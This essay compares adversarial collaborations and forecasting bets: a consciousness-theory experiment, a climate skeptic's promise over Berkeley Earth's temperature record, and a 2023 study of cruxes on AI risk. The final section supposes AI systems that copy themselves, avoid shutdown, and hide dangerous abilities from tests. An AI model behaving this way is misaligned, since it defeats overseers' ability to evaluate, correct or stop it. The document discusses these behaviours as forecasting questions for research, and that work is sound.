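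Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi measures this power with a quantity called phi. He and his colleagues think phi is highest at the back of the cerebral cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections. They hold that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects in that region. So if someone looks at a face for a second and a half, the corresponding activity there should last as long as they see it, and the areas that recognize faces should stay synchronized with the areas that register edges and positions.

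The brain processes many things at once without awareness. According to workspace theory, one of them becomes conscious when a network spanning the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to the systems for speech, memory and decision. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to that network. Dehaene calls this burst of activity "ignition" and expects it about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears. Ignition marks an update, so the network can go quiet while the picture stays the same and should ignite again when the picture vanishes.

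### What the two sides agreed beforehand

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, designed the tests with the theorists and filed the first preregistration in 2019. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) contains the predictions, which the theorists endorsed, and came out four months before anyone presented the results in public.

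Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks, participants watched for a particular face and a particular object, which made other faces and objects relevant to the task and both kinds of letters irrelevant. In other blocks, the letters were relevant and the faces and objects were not. Participants never had to track a picture's direction or duration. Task relevance matters because the prefrontal cortex also handles tasks and decisions, so activity there might have nothing to do with seeing.

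The two theories differed on three questions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what a person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal activity should not help | The prefrontal cortex too, whatever the task |
| What happens while a picture stays on? | Activity specific to the picture lasts as long as the picture does | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it vanishes, with little in between |
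| Which areas synchronize? | Face or object areas with early visual areas, throughout | Face or object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

The preregistration also weighted these predictions differently. The first was critical for workspace theory but not for integrated information theory, whose supporters care about what a network does to itself rather than what an outsider can read from it. The third was critical for both. On the second, integrated information theory had to get both the strength and the content of the activity right, while workspace theory was judged mainly on strength, because content is hard to detect when a picture vanishes. The scoring was lenient. On the first question, a theory passed if the relevant area carried information about category for at least one pair of categories and about orientation for at least one category.

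None of this tests the core of either theory. Nobody can measure phi in a human brain, and "broadcasting" is a claim about computation that other brain areas could in principle carry out. Ferrante and colleagues, who ran the test, acknowledge that a theorist could respond to bad results by claiming that the theory applies to a different part of the brain, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again.

The laboratories that collected and analyzed the data were supposed to have no stake in the outcome. This was nearly true, but the consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Boly, one of the proponents, as an adviser on methods and as head of the Wisconsin site, which recorded from inside patients' brains. For the two noninvasive methods, the teams developed their analysis on a third of the data, preregistered it, and then ran it on the other two thirds. Recordings from inside the brain are too rare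 to split this way, so the most detailed results were not tested on a second sample.

### What the recordings showed

The experiment had 256 participants. The teams scanned 120 with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and locates brain activity precisely but is slow. They scanned another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields within milliseconds but locates their source less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains.

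On the first question, a program learned to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With data from implanted electrodes, it was right more than 95% of the time at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time in the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50%. It succeeded even when it was trained on pictures irrelevant to the task and tested on relevant ones. Both theories were consistent with these results. But when the program had to tell which way a face was pointing, it was right about 95% of the time with data from the back of the brain and did no better than chance with prefrontal data. Those prefrontal data were five to nine times more likely if the area carried no information about orientation than if it did.

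The MRI result was the same. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy was 35%, two points above the 33% expected by chance, and even that difference may have come from signals leaking in from the back of the brain. Whether workspace theory strictly failed here depends on how seriously one takes those two points. The result is a problem for the theory either way, because people could plainly see which way the faces were pointing. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some of what we experience, perhaps categories but not details.

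The second question produced the clearest failure. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 recorded a response when a picture appeared, and none showed the predicted pair of bursts, one at the start and one at the end. The same analysis found that pattern at ten sites in visual cortex, so it could detect it. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted.

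Integrated information theory narrowly passed on this question. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Of the 53 electrodes that responded specifically to faces, only 8 did. Information about whether the picture showed a face or an object persisted, but information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while the face was still visible. The theory passed because the lenient rule required only one lasting feature. The MEG data supported neither theory.

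On the third question, the preregistered measure of synchrony supported neither theory. Face and object areas synchronized with early visual areas only at low frequencies and for no more than the first three quarters of a second, whereas Tononi's side had predicted lasting synchrony at high frequencies. With the implanted electrodes, the team found no synchrony specific to faces or objects between those areas and the prefrontal cortex in the time window Dehaene's side had specified.

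The consortium then tried a different measure, labeled exploratory, which tracks whether signals grow and shrink together. It showed the brief prefrontal link that workspace theory predicts, but still no lasting link at the back of the brain. Both theories had failed the third prediction by the standard fixed in advance, but in the paper's discussion the consortium describes that result as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory and does not list it among the challenges to workspace theory. The comparison was also uneven, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas and 472 were in the prefrontal cortex.

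### How the theorists took it

All four proponents signed a paper whose abstract describes the results as "substantially challenging key tenets of both theories." They also wrote their own interpretations for its supplement, because the consortium had decided to let each side disagree in print.

Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote there that the results supported their first two predictions but not the third. To explain the third result, they said that there were too few electrodes in early visual areas and that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also said that the consortium had departed from the preregistered plan by including electrodes that were active only briefly, which would dilute any lasting effect.

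The last complaint would be serious, but Ferrante and colleagues report similar results using only the electrodes that met the stricter rule. Low-frequency synchrony doesn't support the prediction either, because it was also brief, and most of it was just the two areas reacting to the same picture at the same time. The shortage of electrodes is a better excuse, because doctors place electrodes where patients need them, so nobody could have known the coverage in advance.

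This side does fairly well on the three tests for goalpost shifting. They passed the second by conceding that the prediction had failed by the old standard. The new frequency fails the first, because they had named the old one in the preregistration. On the third, they would hardly have complained about having 12 electrodes if those electrodes had shown lasting synchrony, and they accepted support from 25 out of 657 on the previous question. This is slightly less inconsistent than it sounds, because sparse coverage is more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

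In a separate commentary, some supporters of workspace theory pointed out that clearly visible pictures had set off a prefrontal response at the predicted time even when irrelevant to the task, which many critics had doubted would happen. They added that the experiment could not test the theory's central claim, about the difference between seen and unseen pictures, because participants saw every picture. This is true, and the objection passes the first test because both sides had known about the limitation from the start. The protocol includes a second experiment in which people play a demanding video game and miss some of the faces and objects in the background. But a theory can also fail a test of a less central claim, and the preregistration had listed the absence of a second burst as a challenge to the theory.

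The wording of that prediction was ambiguous. According to one passage in the protocol, workspace theory predicts a burst when the picture appears and "possibly also" when it vanishes. According to another, it predicts the second burst only "if this offset is consciously detected". A supporter could therefore explain a missing second burst by arguing that participants hadn't consciously noticed the pictures disappearing. The consortium scored the results against a later preregistration, which ruled out this argument. It is hard to believe that people looking at a large face on a screen wouldn't notice it disappear, but someone should have settled the point in 2019.

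Dehaene still defends the prefrontal cortex's role in consciousness. His lecture slides from February 2026 (Dehaene, 2026) cite recordings from monkeys that watched ambiguous moving patterns without having to report anything. Prefrontal neurons switched on and off as the animals' perception flipped between upward and downward motion. Direction of motion is a fairly low-level detail, so if human brains work the same way, the recordings are evidence against the idea that the area carries only categories, though they don't explain the missing second burst.

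Kahneman's prediction was about half right. The theorists looked for reasons to discount the results they disliked, but they also issued a joint statement of what had failed. The preregistration defined what would count as a challenge to each theory, but not how much a challenge should lower confidence in it. Ferrante and colleagues end by asking for a formal way to combine results of different weight, which would have been more useful before the experiment.

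### The pseudoscience letter

The consortium first presented its results at a conference in New York in June 2023. There was no official winner, though Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* judged that integrated information theory had arguably done "a little better". That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage that presented it as leading and well tested, because they thought the experiment had tested only side predictions that did not follow from the theory's core. They also found the theory's implications absurd. Scott Aaronson had argued in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates, if large enough, would have more phi than a human brain. He meant this as a refutation, but Tononi accepted the conclusion.

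The philosopher David Chalmers, who also has doubts about the theory, replied that the label was disproportionate and would damage the whole field. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that a theory can be strange, and probably wrong, without being pseudoscience. In 2025 the critics published a longer version of their case in Nature Neuroscience, and Tononi and his colleagues answered in the same journal that their opponents were judging one paradigm by the assumptions of another. Zimmer (2025) wrote in The New York Times that the study had run into the "sharp-elbowed conflicts" its organizers had hoped to avoid.

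The signatories were right that the experiment did not reach the theory's core. The claim about the back of the brain is listed in the protocol as an "auxiliary prediction". But the same is true of workspace theory, whose core is a claim about computation and not about the prefrontal cortex, and the signatories did not call that theory pseudoscience in their letter. Someone who thinks that testing only auxiliary claims disqualifies a theory ought to apply the rule to both. Two of the signatories, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, came closer to doing so in October 2026, when they argued in the journal Neuron that the field's grand theories in general have not proved their worth (reported in Highfield 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*).

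### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

The New York conference also settled a bet. In 1998, after a day of talks in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. As Chalmers later recalled the terms, the signature had to be a small set of neurons with a short list of distinctive properties. Koch told Zimmer (2023) that drink and enthusiasm had played a part, and said, "When you're young, you've got to believe things will be simple." The bet might have lapsed if Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist who had also been in Bremen, had not brought it up again in 2018.

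The bet had no adjudicator, so Koch and Chalmers judged it themselves. Just after the consortium's results were presented, they agreed in front of an audience in New York that nobody had found a clear neural signature of consciousness, and Koch handed over the wine. The experiment could hardly have decided the bet in Koch's favor, though Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* treats it as backing for his concession. Ferrante and colleagues designed their study to find where two theories fail, and they say that discovering the signature was not its aim. To win, Koch needed broad agreement on a signature by 2023, and it was obvious without any new data that there was none.

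Koch conceded that his forecast about the speed of science was wrong, but not that the signature doesn't exist or that integrated information theory is wrong. He offered to make the same bet for another 25 years. Still, he said in public that he had lost, which none of the theorists had to do over the experiment. The bet's terms were loose, but its deadline and yes-or-no question made his admission possible, and both men wanted to settle it fairly.

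### What the experiment changed

Negro argues in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions* that it was a mistake to expect the experiment to eliminate a theory. He compares it with the eclipse observations of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds and Newton's predicted 0.87, and two expeditions measured about 1.98 and 1.61. No other theory under consideration predicted a value close to Einstein's. But several theories of consciousness place it at the back of the brain, and several others give the prefrontal cortex an essential role. Evidence favoring the back of the brain therefore supports integrated information theory over workspace theory, but does little to support it over other theories that also place consciousness there.

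Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, recalls that he and Seth counted 22 brain-based theories in 2022, and that a broader survey two years later found more than 200. Because the theories overlap, a failed prediction can count against several of them, which makes it more useful. Some "higher-order" theories, for example, hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see, so the failure to find information about orientation there is as much a problem for them as for Dehaene. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an assessment from October 2026, concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) traces the impasse to an assumption the rival theories share, that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

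Before this experiment, supporters of each theory mostly tested it on their own, with methods they had chosen. Now defenders of workspace theory have to say what happens in the brain when a picture disappears, and defenders of integrated information theory have to say where the lasting synchrony is. The consortium has also released its data, including the MEG recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so outsiders can check the analyses and try their own. The format has spread, and Rony Hirschhorn, a member of the consortium, told The Transmitter (2025) that the project is one of five such collaborations between rival theories of consciousness.

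One of the new projects addresses the main excuse for the missing synchrony. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped Dehaene develop workspace theory. In animals, researchers can choose where to put the electrodes and can record from single neurons. Boly, Koch and Tononi had already named the monkey recordings as the place to look for the synchrony that wasn't found in people. If it is absent in monkeys too, they can no longer blame the 12 electrodes.

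## A climate skeptic's promise to accept a new temperature record

In March 2011 the American blogger Anthony Watts promised to accept whatever a new study of the world's temperature records found, even if it proved him wrong. This was a broader promise than any of the consciousness theorists made. Watts is a former television weatherman whose blog, Watts Up With That?, is popular with people who doubt mainstream climate science. He had long argued that badly placed weather stations exaggerate global warming. In a letter published by the office of Senator John Barrasso, senators said they had based their concerns about NASA's climate data on a report by Watts and the meteorologist Joseph D'Aleo.

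### Four objections to the record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the new study. He thought climate scientists had ignored outside critics such as Watts. According to Scientific American's *I Stick to Science*, though, he was already convinced that climate change was real and that humans were probably part of the cause. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to recalculate how much the land had warmed. The existing estimates came from two American agencies, NASA and NOAA, and a British group.

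In his *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Muller (2011) told Congress that the project had received $623,087. The largest sums were $188,587 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, $150,000 from the foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, and $100,000 from a climate research fund created by Bill Gates. According to Berkeley Earth, the donors had no influence over the methods or the results.

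Critics of the official records had four main objections. The three groups used only 12% to 22% of roughly 39,000 available stations, and might have picked ones that had warmed unusually fast. Many stations stood next to buildings or parking lots. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so a station on the edge of a growing town might record warming caused by the town's growth. And when a station moved or got a new thermometer, the groups adjusted its data, sometimes by hand, which could introduce new errors.

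Muller's team planned to use nearly all the stations, with unadjusted data where available. If a station's readings jumped abruptly, a program would split the record there and treat the parts as separate stations, so nobody had to decide how large a correction to make.

To test the objection about siting, Muller's team needed Watts's station ratings, which he gave Muller before publishing them. Watts and his volunteers had rated about 1,000 of the 1,218 stations in the main American network. Of those, 70% fell into the worst two of five official classes, with expected errors of at least 2 °C, while the warming in dispute was only about 0.6 °C over fifty years.

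### The promise and the first results

On March 6, 2011, Watts promised on his blog to accept the result "even if it proves my premise wrong." He liked the method and saw no conditions attached to the funding. He had also visited the team in Berkeley, according to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST u-turn as study indicates warming*.

Muller testified before a House committee on March 31. A random 2% of the stations showed about 0.7 °C of warming since 1957, much like the official records, and the badly sited American stations had not warmed faster than the well-sited ones. In Salon's *Climate skeptics lose their cool* (2011), Andrew Leonard set Watts's promise beside a furious post from his blog claiming that Muller had "totally destroyed any credibility". But a guest contributor, Willis Eschenbach, wrote the post, as Leonard made clear in a follow-up, *How to make climate skeptics angry*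 (2011). Watts himself complained that Muller had gone public with preliminary work before releasing the data, as reported in Climate Etc.'s *Congressional Hearing on Climate Change* (2011). He sent lawmakers a rebuttal.

This complaint was fair. Muller warned the committee that he had not yet corrected for many known biases, and that his results might no longer match the official records once he did. He also announced a conclusion drawn from Watts's unpublished ratings, which Eschenbach said the volunteers had shared "in confidence". Some scientists who accepted global warming objected to the early announcement too.

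On October 20 Berkeley Earth released its data, its programs and drafts of four papers. It estimated that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, 2% less than NOAA's figure. The team had answers to all four objections:

| Objection | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of stations | Used nearly all of them | Close match to the official records |
| Poor siting | Compared American stations by Watts's ratings | Poor stations warmed 0.014 °C per century less, ± 0.028 |
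| Urban heating | Compared 16,132 rural sites with the full set | No detectable effect on the global land average |
| Adjustments | Split records instead of adjusting them | Close match to the official records |

A thermometer beside a parking lot may read 3 °C too high, but if it was also 3 °C too high in 1960, it still shows the right amount of warming. Muller, Curry and colleagues suggest in *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in the United States* that this is why poorly sited stations still gave accurate trends. Only a change in the surroundings, such as a new building, would distort the trend.

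The paper by Muller's team was a rough draft. The team counted stations in the middle quality class as acceptable, which Watts's team had not done. In a simple comparison of average trends, the worse stations warmed slightly faster than the better ones under Muller's grouping, and slightly slower if the middle class counted as poor. Neither difference was statistically significant. Muller's team also made a subtraction error, reporting the second difference as 0.105 °C per century when the averages in their table give 0.155.

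### Watts's objections

Watts responded with a headline saying that the project "puts PR before peer review", which Kloor's *Climate Wattage* (2011) quotes alongside the March promise. *Spinning and armwaving deniers decide how best to deny BEST* (2011), a critic's blog post, quotes him calling the release "another rush to judgement". He also complained of spelling mistakes and said the team should have studied 30 years instead of 60.

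He had some support on peer review from inside the project. The climatologist Judith Curry, a co-author of the papers, defended their early release. But Curry (2011) thought that two of the four, including the one on station quality, were not ready, and that Muller was overselling the results. Muller had just told readers of The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by EarthSky, that "you should not be a skeptic, at least not any longer." The papers could not support that, because they did not examine what had caused the warming. Most skeptics, Curry pointed out, cared far more about the cause than about the land record, so the record was hardly a crux for them.

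Watts had not made peer review a condition in March, and its absence was only a reason to wait. The Journal of Geophysical Research refused to consider the main results until it had accepted a separate paper on the methods, so Berkeley Earth turned to a new statistics journal, which published several of its papers. Steven Mosher co-wrote one of them, *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average* (Wickham, Rohde and colleagues, 2013). He had written a book attacking climate scientists and had complained in October 2011 that the project's code was not in a language people could freely use. A skeptic could still object that a new journal is easier to get into. Watts could have prevented this objection by naming acceptable journals beforehand.

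The objection about the 30-year period sounds stronger, but it can't explain why Watts rejected the result about average temperatures, because his own team had already found the same result for that period. In a 2011 paper, Souleymane Fall, Watts and others examined 1979 to 2008 and found that poor siting exaggerated the warming of daily low temperatures and understated that of daily highs. The two errors nearly canceled, so average temperatures rose at almost the same rate at good and bad stations. Muller and colleagues noted that none of their conclusions disagreed with this paper. The objection does have some basis, since Watts's volunteers had rated the stations as they stood in recent years, and a station's surroundings are more likely to have been different in earlier decades.

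Watts also maintained, as quoted by Grist, that skeptics had "always conceded" some warming and that the dispute was about "magnitude, uncertainties, and cause". He wrote this in March 2011, so he was consistent within that year, but the claim is hard to reconcile with his 2010 report with D'Aleo. According to a reader's comment under *Spinning and armwaving deniers*, they wrote in that report that data tampering meant nobody could credibly assert "any significant 'global warming'" in the 20th century.

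In July 2012 Watts released a draft paper of his own, using a newer system for rating stations. Reason's *New Analysis Concludes that Half of U.S. Warming is Artificial* reports his warming rates for 1979 to 2008 as 0.155 °C per decade at well-sited stations, 0.248 at poorly sited ones, and 0.309 in NOAA's adjusted record. If he was right, about half the official American warming was an error. But the draft had a serious gap. Many American observers had switched from reading their thermometers in the afternoon to the morning, which lowers the recorded average, and Watts had not accounted for this. RealClimate (2012), a blog by climate scientists, reported that one of his allies, Roger Pielke Sr., conceded that accounting for it might confirm or overturn the conclusion.

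Watts later addressed the problem in Climate Etc.'s *Watts et al.: Temperature station siting matters* (2015), which presents a new analysis of 410 stations that had not moved or changed their reading times. The well-sited ones showed about two thirds of the official trend, up from half in the draft. This is a real argument, and it would matter if it held worldwide. But the blog Variable Variability (2015) suggested that these stations may have been worse sited decades ago, which would have made their early readings a little too warm and their warming look too small. The difference did appear mainly in the first two decades, and a newer network of pristine stations showed slightly more warming, if anything. Watts's best objection to Muller's 60-year analysis was that present-day ratings may not describe the past, and this applies to his own analysis as well.

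Watts does badly on the three tests for goalpost shifting. He first demanded published, checkable work after hearing Muller's preliminary result, though still months before the October release. He did not concede that, by the standard he set in March, the project had found against him. The evidence on the third test is unusually good because he soon had a result he liked. He released his 2012 draft before peer review and justified this by quoting Muller's defense of the same practice (Borepatch, 2012). According to Skeptical Science, he faulted Muller in one interview because Muller's papers "have not passed peer review", and in another cited his own unreviewed study as evidence.

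### Muller's change of mind

Muller (2012) called himself "a converted skeptic" in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, an op-ed in The New York Times. He wrote that three years earlier he had seen problems that threw doubt on the existence of global warming. He now believed that it was real and that humans were almost entirely responsible. In the passage reproduced by Occidental College, he estimated that the land had warmed by 2.5 °F (1.4 °C) over 250 years, including 1.5 °F in the last 50.

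His team had compared the temperature curve with volcanic eruptions, solar activity and carbon dioxide, and found that human emissions of greenhouse gases fit best. This is weaker evidence than his confident tone suggests, since two curves can match for other reasons. Berkeley Earth says the match does not prove the cause, but that any rival explanation must fit the data at least as well.

Muller clearly passes the second test, because he told a large audience that his doubts had been mistaken. The first is harder to apply, because he had not said beforehand what would convince him that humans were to blame for the warming. On the third, he told Congress before the work was finished that his results might contradict the official records. When the results agreed with those records, he published them, although they disappointed the politicians who had invited him.

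Muller's "total turnaround" was probably smaller than he made it sound. The conservative writer Steven Hayward, quoted by Legal Planet (2012), pointed to a 2008 interview in which Muller already sounded close to the scientific consensus. In his March 2011 testimony, Muller also assumed for the sake of argument that humans caused 0.6 of the 0.7 °C of recent warming. He had real doubts about the quality of the data, which the project resolved, but he had less far to move on the cause of the warming.

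### A precise bet that nobody paid

Watts could escape his promise partly because it was vague. James Annan, a British climate modeler, made a bet with much tighter terms. In 2005 he bet $10,000 against Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, two Russian solar physicists who expected a weaker sun to cool the planet. DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports that Annan would win if 2012 to 2017 was warmer on average than 1998 to 2003, according to the U.S. National Climatic Data Center. A strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) had made 1998 exceptionally hot, so the Russians had some reason to think they would win.

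The two solar physicists clearly lost the bet. *Climate bets* (2018) puts the earlier period at 0.30 °C above the 1971–2000 average and the later one at 0.55 °C. According to Layzej, in *climate modeller wins $10,000 wager against Solar physicists*, Annan had assumed that the scientists' reputations would be enough to make them pay. But RealClimate (2021) reported that, as of February 2021, the two had neither paid nor answered his emails.

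Other losers did pay. Around 2011 the economist Chris Hope challenged a conference of skeptics to bet that 2015 would not be hotter than 2008. He and Annan won against Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge. *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016) quotes Hope as saying he was £1,334 richer. People worried about the climate can be slow to pay too. Joe Romm, a prominent climate blogger, lost a bet to Annan and others that the Arctic would soon be nearly free of summer ice, and he still hadn't paid them by February 2021.

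### Why Muller moved and the others did not

Muller had designed the test himself to answer questions that bothered him, so he had little reason to call it unfair. Watts had supplied the station ratings, but he and Muller never agreed on the period, the grouping of stations or the stage at which a result would count, which left Watts free to object to each of these later. The Russians had no such objections available because they had accepted every term of their bet, and they stopped answering.

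Watts's promise to accept "whatever result they produce" sounded generous because it had no conditions, but that also made it easy to escape. He could have promised to stop blaming bad siting if, in a published analysis of 1979 to 2008, poorly sited stations warmed less than 0.05 °C per decade faster than well-sited ones. He and Muller would also have needed to agree in advance on a rating system, since Watts got a gap of 0.093 °C per decade in 2012 after switching to a new one.

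Even that would only have made Watts's loss obvious. Admitting it would have meant giving up a central argument of his blog, while the people who mocked him for breaking his promise mostly opposed him already. Muller lost the goodwill of many skeptics but won respect from climate scientists and space in The New York Times to explain himself. Mashnich and Bashkirtsev saved $10,000 by staying silent, and the losers of bets about AI face the same temptation whenever no third party holds the stakes.

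## The 2023 search for questions that would settle AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions that would be answered by 2030, and to state in numbers how an answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. This was much more specific than what Watts did, since he promised to accept any result but never said which number would count against him. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

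The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The institute recruited 11 skeptics from a tournament it had run in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that specialists and generalists in that tournament barely changed each other's views in four months. All 11 skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and two were experts in a relevant field. To find the concerned group, the institute started with recommendations from staff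 at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. It wanted 11 people who would put the risk above 10%, but two of those it recruited turned out to put it lower.

The project ran for eight weeks, mostly on a private forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant. Skeptics did extra reading on the case for concern and could question experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two participants had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes.

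Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and gave the forecast they would make on the ultimate question if it was.

### How far the forecasts moved

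The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. The small rise among skeptics overstates how much they were persuaded. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, while the group's average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but they attributed little of the change to the skeptics. Three cited the public response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were paying attention, and leading figures in the field had signed a statement about the danger. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely. A fourth had found that early humans were less deadly to related species than expected. A fifth gave more weight to an AI takeover that leaves some people alive, partly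 because of discussions on the forum. The sixth gave no reason.

One skeptic started with a forecast of 0.000001% and thought events over the next seven years had an even chance of changing it, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

People who take part in adversarial collaborations often report more change in beliefs than this. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The 2023 participants ran no experiment, so they could respond only to arguments and the news.

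### Measuring how much a question matters

To rank the cruxes, the institute calculated the value of information (VOI) of each one. Let U stand for catastrophe and C for a yes to the crux. VOI compares the forecast a person would hold after each answer with the one they hold today, and weights each comparison by how likely they think that answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

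D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It gives the average penalty, under a common scoring rule for forecasts, for giving a probability of q when the right probability is p. The study uses base-10 logarithms. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

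They illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her forecast to 28%. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so without such an AI she must drop to 15.7%. D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, so its expected value is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

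That number means little on its own, so the study compares it with the VOI of a perfect crux, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a perfect crux has a VOI of 0.217, so Alice's question scores 2.1% of the maximum. This is low for a question that would move her by 8 points if the answer were yes, but it was typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

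Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

The gap is the sum of D in both directions, which equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds. The weight, w, is a compromise between the probabilities the two people give to the crux, calculated by taking the square root of the product of their odds and converting the result back to a probability. The study calls a question a convergent crux if VOD is positive, meaning the pair should disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if VOD is negative.

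In the appendix's example, Alice now puts the chance of doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, a gap of 1.28. Both would say 60% if there were artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. Without AGI, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%, a gap of 1.53. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will come and Bob is 99% sure that it won't, so w is 50%. The expected gap is therefore half of 1.53, and VOD is about 0.52. But neither believes that 50%, because Alice is nearly certain that the gap will vanish and Bob is nearly certain that it will grow.

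### The strongest convergent crux

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild." METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. The question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. No other question was the best for more than seven.

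Even so, it would not do much. The study works through the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

A yes answer gets a compromise weight of 22.2%. On the logarithmic scale, the expected gap is then 5.35% smaller than today's. Reducing today's gap of 22.7 points by 5.35% gives the published figure of 21.5, while weighting the gaps in points directly gives 21.7. By either method, waiting seven years for the answer to the best available question should narrow the gap by about one point.

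Almost all of that one-point change comes from Yael. Yael's forecast would be 11.1 points higher after a yes than after a no, and Yael puts the probability of a yes 9.3 percentage points above the compromise weight. Multiplying the two gives 1.0 point, which is how far Yael's forecast should fall on average if the compromise weight is right. Blake's forecast hardly changes after either answer. The same arithmetic predicts that a question will narrow the gap between a pair like this if the answer the skeptic thinks more likely would also reassure the concerned person.

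Unlike Blake, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk after a yes, from 0.1% to 1%, although an appendix gives a smaller rise, to 0.25%. Two skeptics would go to 5%, one of them from 0.02%, because they saw a self-copying AI that nobody could track down as a real danger. But most skeptics thought a yes very unlikely, so these increases add little to the expected convergence.

The concerned participants disagreed about how a yes should change their forecasts. Five would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, because such abilities would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would drop from 60% to 3%. This participant argued that a dangerous system clever enough to escape would hide its abilities in a test, so a system that revealed them was probably aligned with human interests. The argument may be too neat, but it shows that two people who are both very worried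 about AI can interpret the same test result in opposite ways.

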